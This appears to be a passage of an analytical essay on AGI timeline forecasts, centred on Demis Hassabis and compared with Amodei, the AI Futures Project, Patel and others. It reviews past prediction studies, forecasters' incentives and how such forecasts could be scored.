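The forecast of Anthropic's Dario Amodei hardly moved. According to Kanchwala, in January 2025 he expected AI to be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years. A year later, on stage with Hassabis in Davos, he said perhaps one to two years. Both ranges run from January 2027 to January 2028. Over the same twelve months, Hassabis's midpoint moved from January 2029 to July 2033. Both men followed that year's news from inside a leading laboratory, so the news alone didn't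 require a shift of four and a half years. Much of the shift must have come from Hassabis himself or from his choice of words.

### November 2026

In the autumn, several forecasters moved their dates earlier within weeks of each other. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

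Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives a superhuman researcher by about July or September 2027, while extending the productivity gains that engineers report gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. These methods aren't independent, since several use the same few months of data. METR's estimate was also very uncertain.

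Three days later Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Hassabis in 2024, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expected it by 2030. He described it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Hassabis would probably call that AGI, since he reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain could do. So the two men are forecasting similar things, and Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is if anything the earlier.

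The two also agree that models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel told his co-host that he had argued for a year and a half that this makes models less productive. He thought it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. His earlier date assumes that AI will first take over AI research, which would then make years of progress in a single year.

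Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation, a harder target, was 2040. Erdil expected robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. The two agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that either one called for serious preparation.

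| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than humans at everything | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Altman, as TIME reported in April 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 |
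| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2045 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In 2017 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrongly expected AGI by 2019 or 2021, according to Sherwood News. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI," which makes sense only under a much looser definition than Hassabis's.

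The shared direction suggests that Hassabis's change in October was mostly a response to what everyone in the field could see. He spoke two weeks before METR published, so he wasn't following the others. But Patel and the AI Futures Project both cited METR, and people in this small field read and debate each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

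Surveys of AI researchers don't settle the matter either. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Voss cites, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The question gave no date, though people often quote the result against short timelines. A researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the missing ideas within five years, a view Hassabis himself leaned toward in January 2026.

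Surveys that ask for dates tend to get later ones than public statements give. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, compared the two for similar kinds of people and found that the survey dates were 0 to 23 years later, though its author called the check very cursory. A likely reason is that people who expect no exciting developments soon rarely write books saying so.

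### How past predictions have fared

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to 1950, and reduced each to a single year. When a prediction was a range, they used the midpoint, rounded down. The range Hassabis gave in June 2025 would become 2032 under this method.

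The predictions were often fifty years apart. Many put AI about 20 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that the study attributed to experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts. One popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant but won't be proved wrong during that researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

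Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared as both experts and non-experts. The correction, which Armstrong and Sotala accepted, removes the support for their claim that experts' dates look just like amateurs'.

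Armstrong counted the predictions again by profession and still found a cluster, though a weaker one, with 36% putting AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The numbers in each group were small. Still, a 20-year forecast from people about to found an AGI company was close to the most ordinary prediction possible in 2010.

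Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions had about the same spread of waiting times as the rest. This is weak evidence because 15 is a small sample and a long forecast made recently can't have failed yet. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases, starting with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. That paper came out two years before Grace's correction, so it doesn't independently confirm the 2012 comparison.

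The theoretical part of the 2012 study doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody has had feedback on a forecast of AGI. The study also separates "grind", the steady work that project managers can schedule, from insights, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it treats as almost impossible to date. Hassabis did fairly well on that kind of question when he said in the spring of 2025 that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem, though "soon" is vague. In April 2026 he put even odds on AGI still needing big new ideas, so by his own account there was about a 50% chance that his forecast depended on the kind of progress that people are worst at predicting.

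One of these criticisms doesn't apply to his recent dates. A forecast of 2029 or 2030 is far too near to belong to the 20-year cluster, and Hassabis, who was born in 1976, will probably still be working then.

### What a laboratory head gains from a date

An early date helps to attract investors and staff. It also makes governments listen, which Hassabis told Axios was partly why he had used provocative terms in May. A late date can be useful too, because it calms people who fear the technology, as he was often trying to do in 2015, and gives regulators less reason to act at once. Saying that AGI depends on breakthroughs also makes a laboratory known for inventing things look good, and in 2026 Google was more comfortable discussing that than its delayed models.

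If these incentives determined his dates, the dates should have changed when the incentives did. That happened between 2015 and 2023, when he went from reassuring the public to running Google's side of a race. But the incentives don't explain why he lengthened his range in March 2025, in the middle of that race, or why he gave his shortest range in October 2026, after handing over the job of selling Gemini. Pressures that all laboratory heads share also can't explain why Amodei's date was years earlier than Hassabis's.

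Forecasters outside the laboratories also have motives. The AI Futures Project wants the industry to pause, and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. A podcaster can benefit from a bold forecast.

Selection probably affects these forecasts more than dishonesty does. People who think AGI is a century away rarely start companies to build it, so the heads of such companies would lean towards early dates even if they were all sincere. This bias is hard to correct by looking at what a forecaster has to gain, because it predates the company.

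### Why matching the 2010 plan proves little

Hassabis's 2010 and 2026 forecasts are both his own opinions, so they could match and still be wrong in the same way. He knew about the first when he gave the second. He has also told the story of the plan many times, and a forecast of 2030 makes it a better story.

Even if AGI arrives in 2030, the plan will deserve only modest credit as a prediction. Suppose that one forecaster in ten had real skill in 2010 and that all the skilled ones would have chosen a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Suppose the unskilled ones chose such dates 34% of the time, the share in Armstrong and Sotala's larger group. If AGI then arrives in that period, the chance that a forecaster who predicted it was skilled is

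0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.34) ≈ 25%

That is better than the 10% we started with, but the forecaster was still probably lucky. We invented the one-in-ten figure, and our assumption about skilled forecasters is generous. A founder who spends 20 years building the thing he forecast also has some influence over when it arrives, so a correct forecast would show skill at running a laboratory as much as skill at prediction. Hassabis already deserves some credit because, unlike Sutskever, he didn't name a year that has since passed without AGI.

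### How to score the forecast

To score Hassabis we would need a date, a probability and a definition. He has rarely given a probability. A common measure, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. His clearest probability was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which scores 0.25 whatever happens and so can't reveal whether he has any skill. If "plus or minus a year" means one standard deviation, the May forecast implies a 69% chance by the end of 2030. That would score 0.10 if AGI has arrived by then and 0.48 if it hasn't. The October forecast would be the most revealing of all if he attached a number to it, because a confident forecast with a near date can fail badly.

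Anyone scoring Hassabis would also have to choose which forecast to score. If AGI arrives between January 2028 and January 2036, the date will fall inside at least one window he gave in 2025 or 2026. Forecasting tournaments often avoid this problem by scoring the forecast in effect each day and averaging the results. Under that rule, the five-to-ten-year range would count for the months when he was repeating it, and he couldn't choose his most accurate forecast afterwards.

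The definition of AGI may cause the longest arguments. Metaculus, a site where people forecast events for points, has a long-running question on general AI. To meet its criteria, a system must, among other things, pass as human in a long conversation and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Those criteria are easier to judge than "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", but a machine could meet them without having an original idea about physics. Hassabis would need to name his judges and the evidence they should accept before anyone could usefully argue over whether a system met his definition.

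Shorter-term predictions can give us some evidence while we wait. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario. The grade is a rough guide because it changed this much in nine months, but the forecasters could see where they had been wrong and revise their dates.

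Hassabis hasn't published a comparable list of milestones, but a few of his remarks can be checked. Kanchwala cites a report that Hassabis warned a conference in Dublin in October of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards. That period ends in late 2028, about when his latest window for AGI opens. His company Isomorphic Labs planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, but that deadline tests the company's schedule more than his views on AGI. A dated prediction about continual learning would be more useful, since he has said for years that AGI needs it, and a system that keeps learning after its release would be much easier to recognise than AGI.
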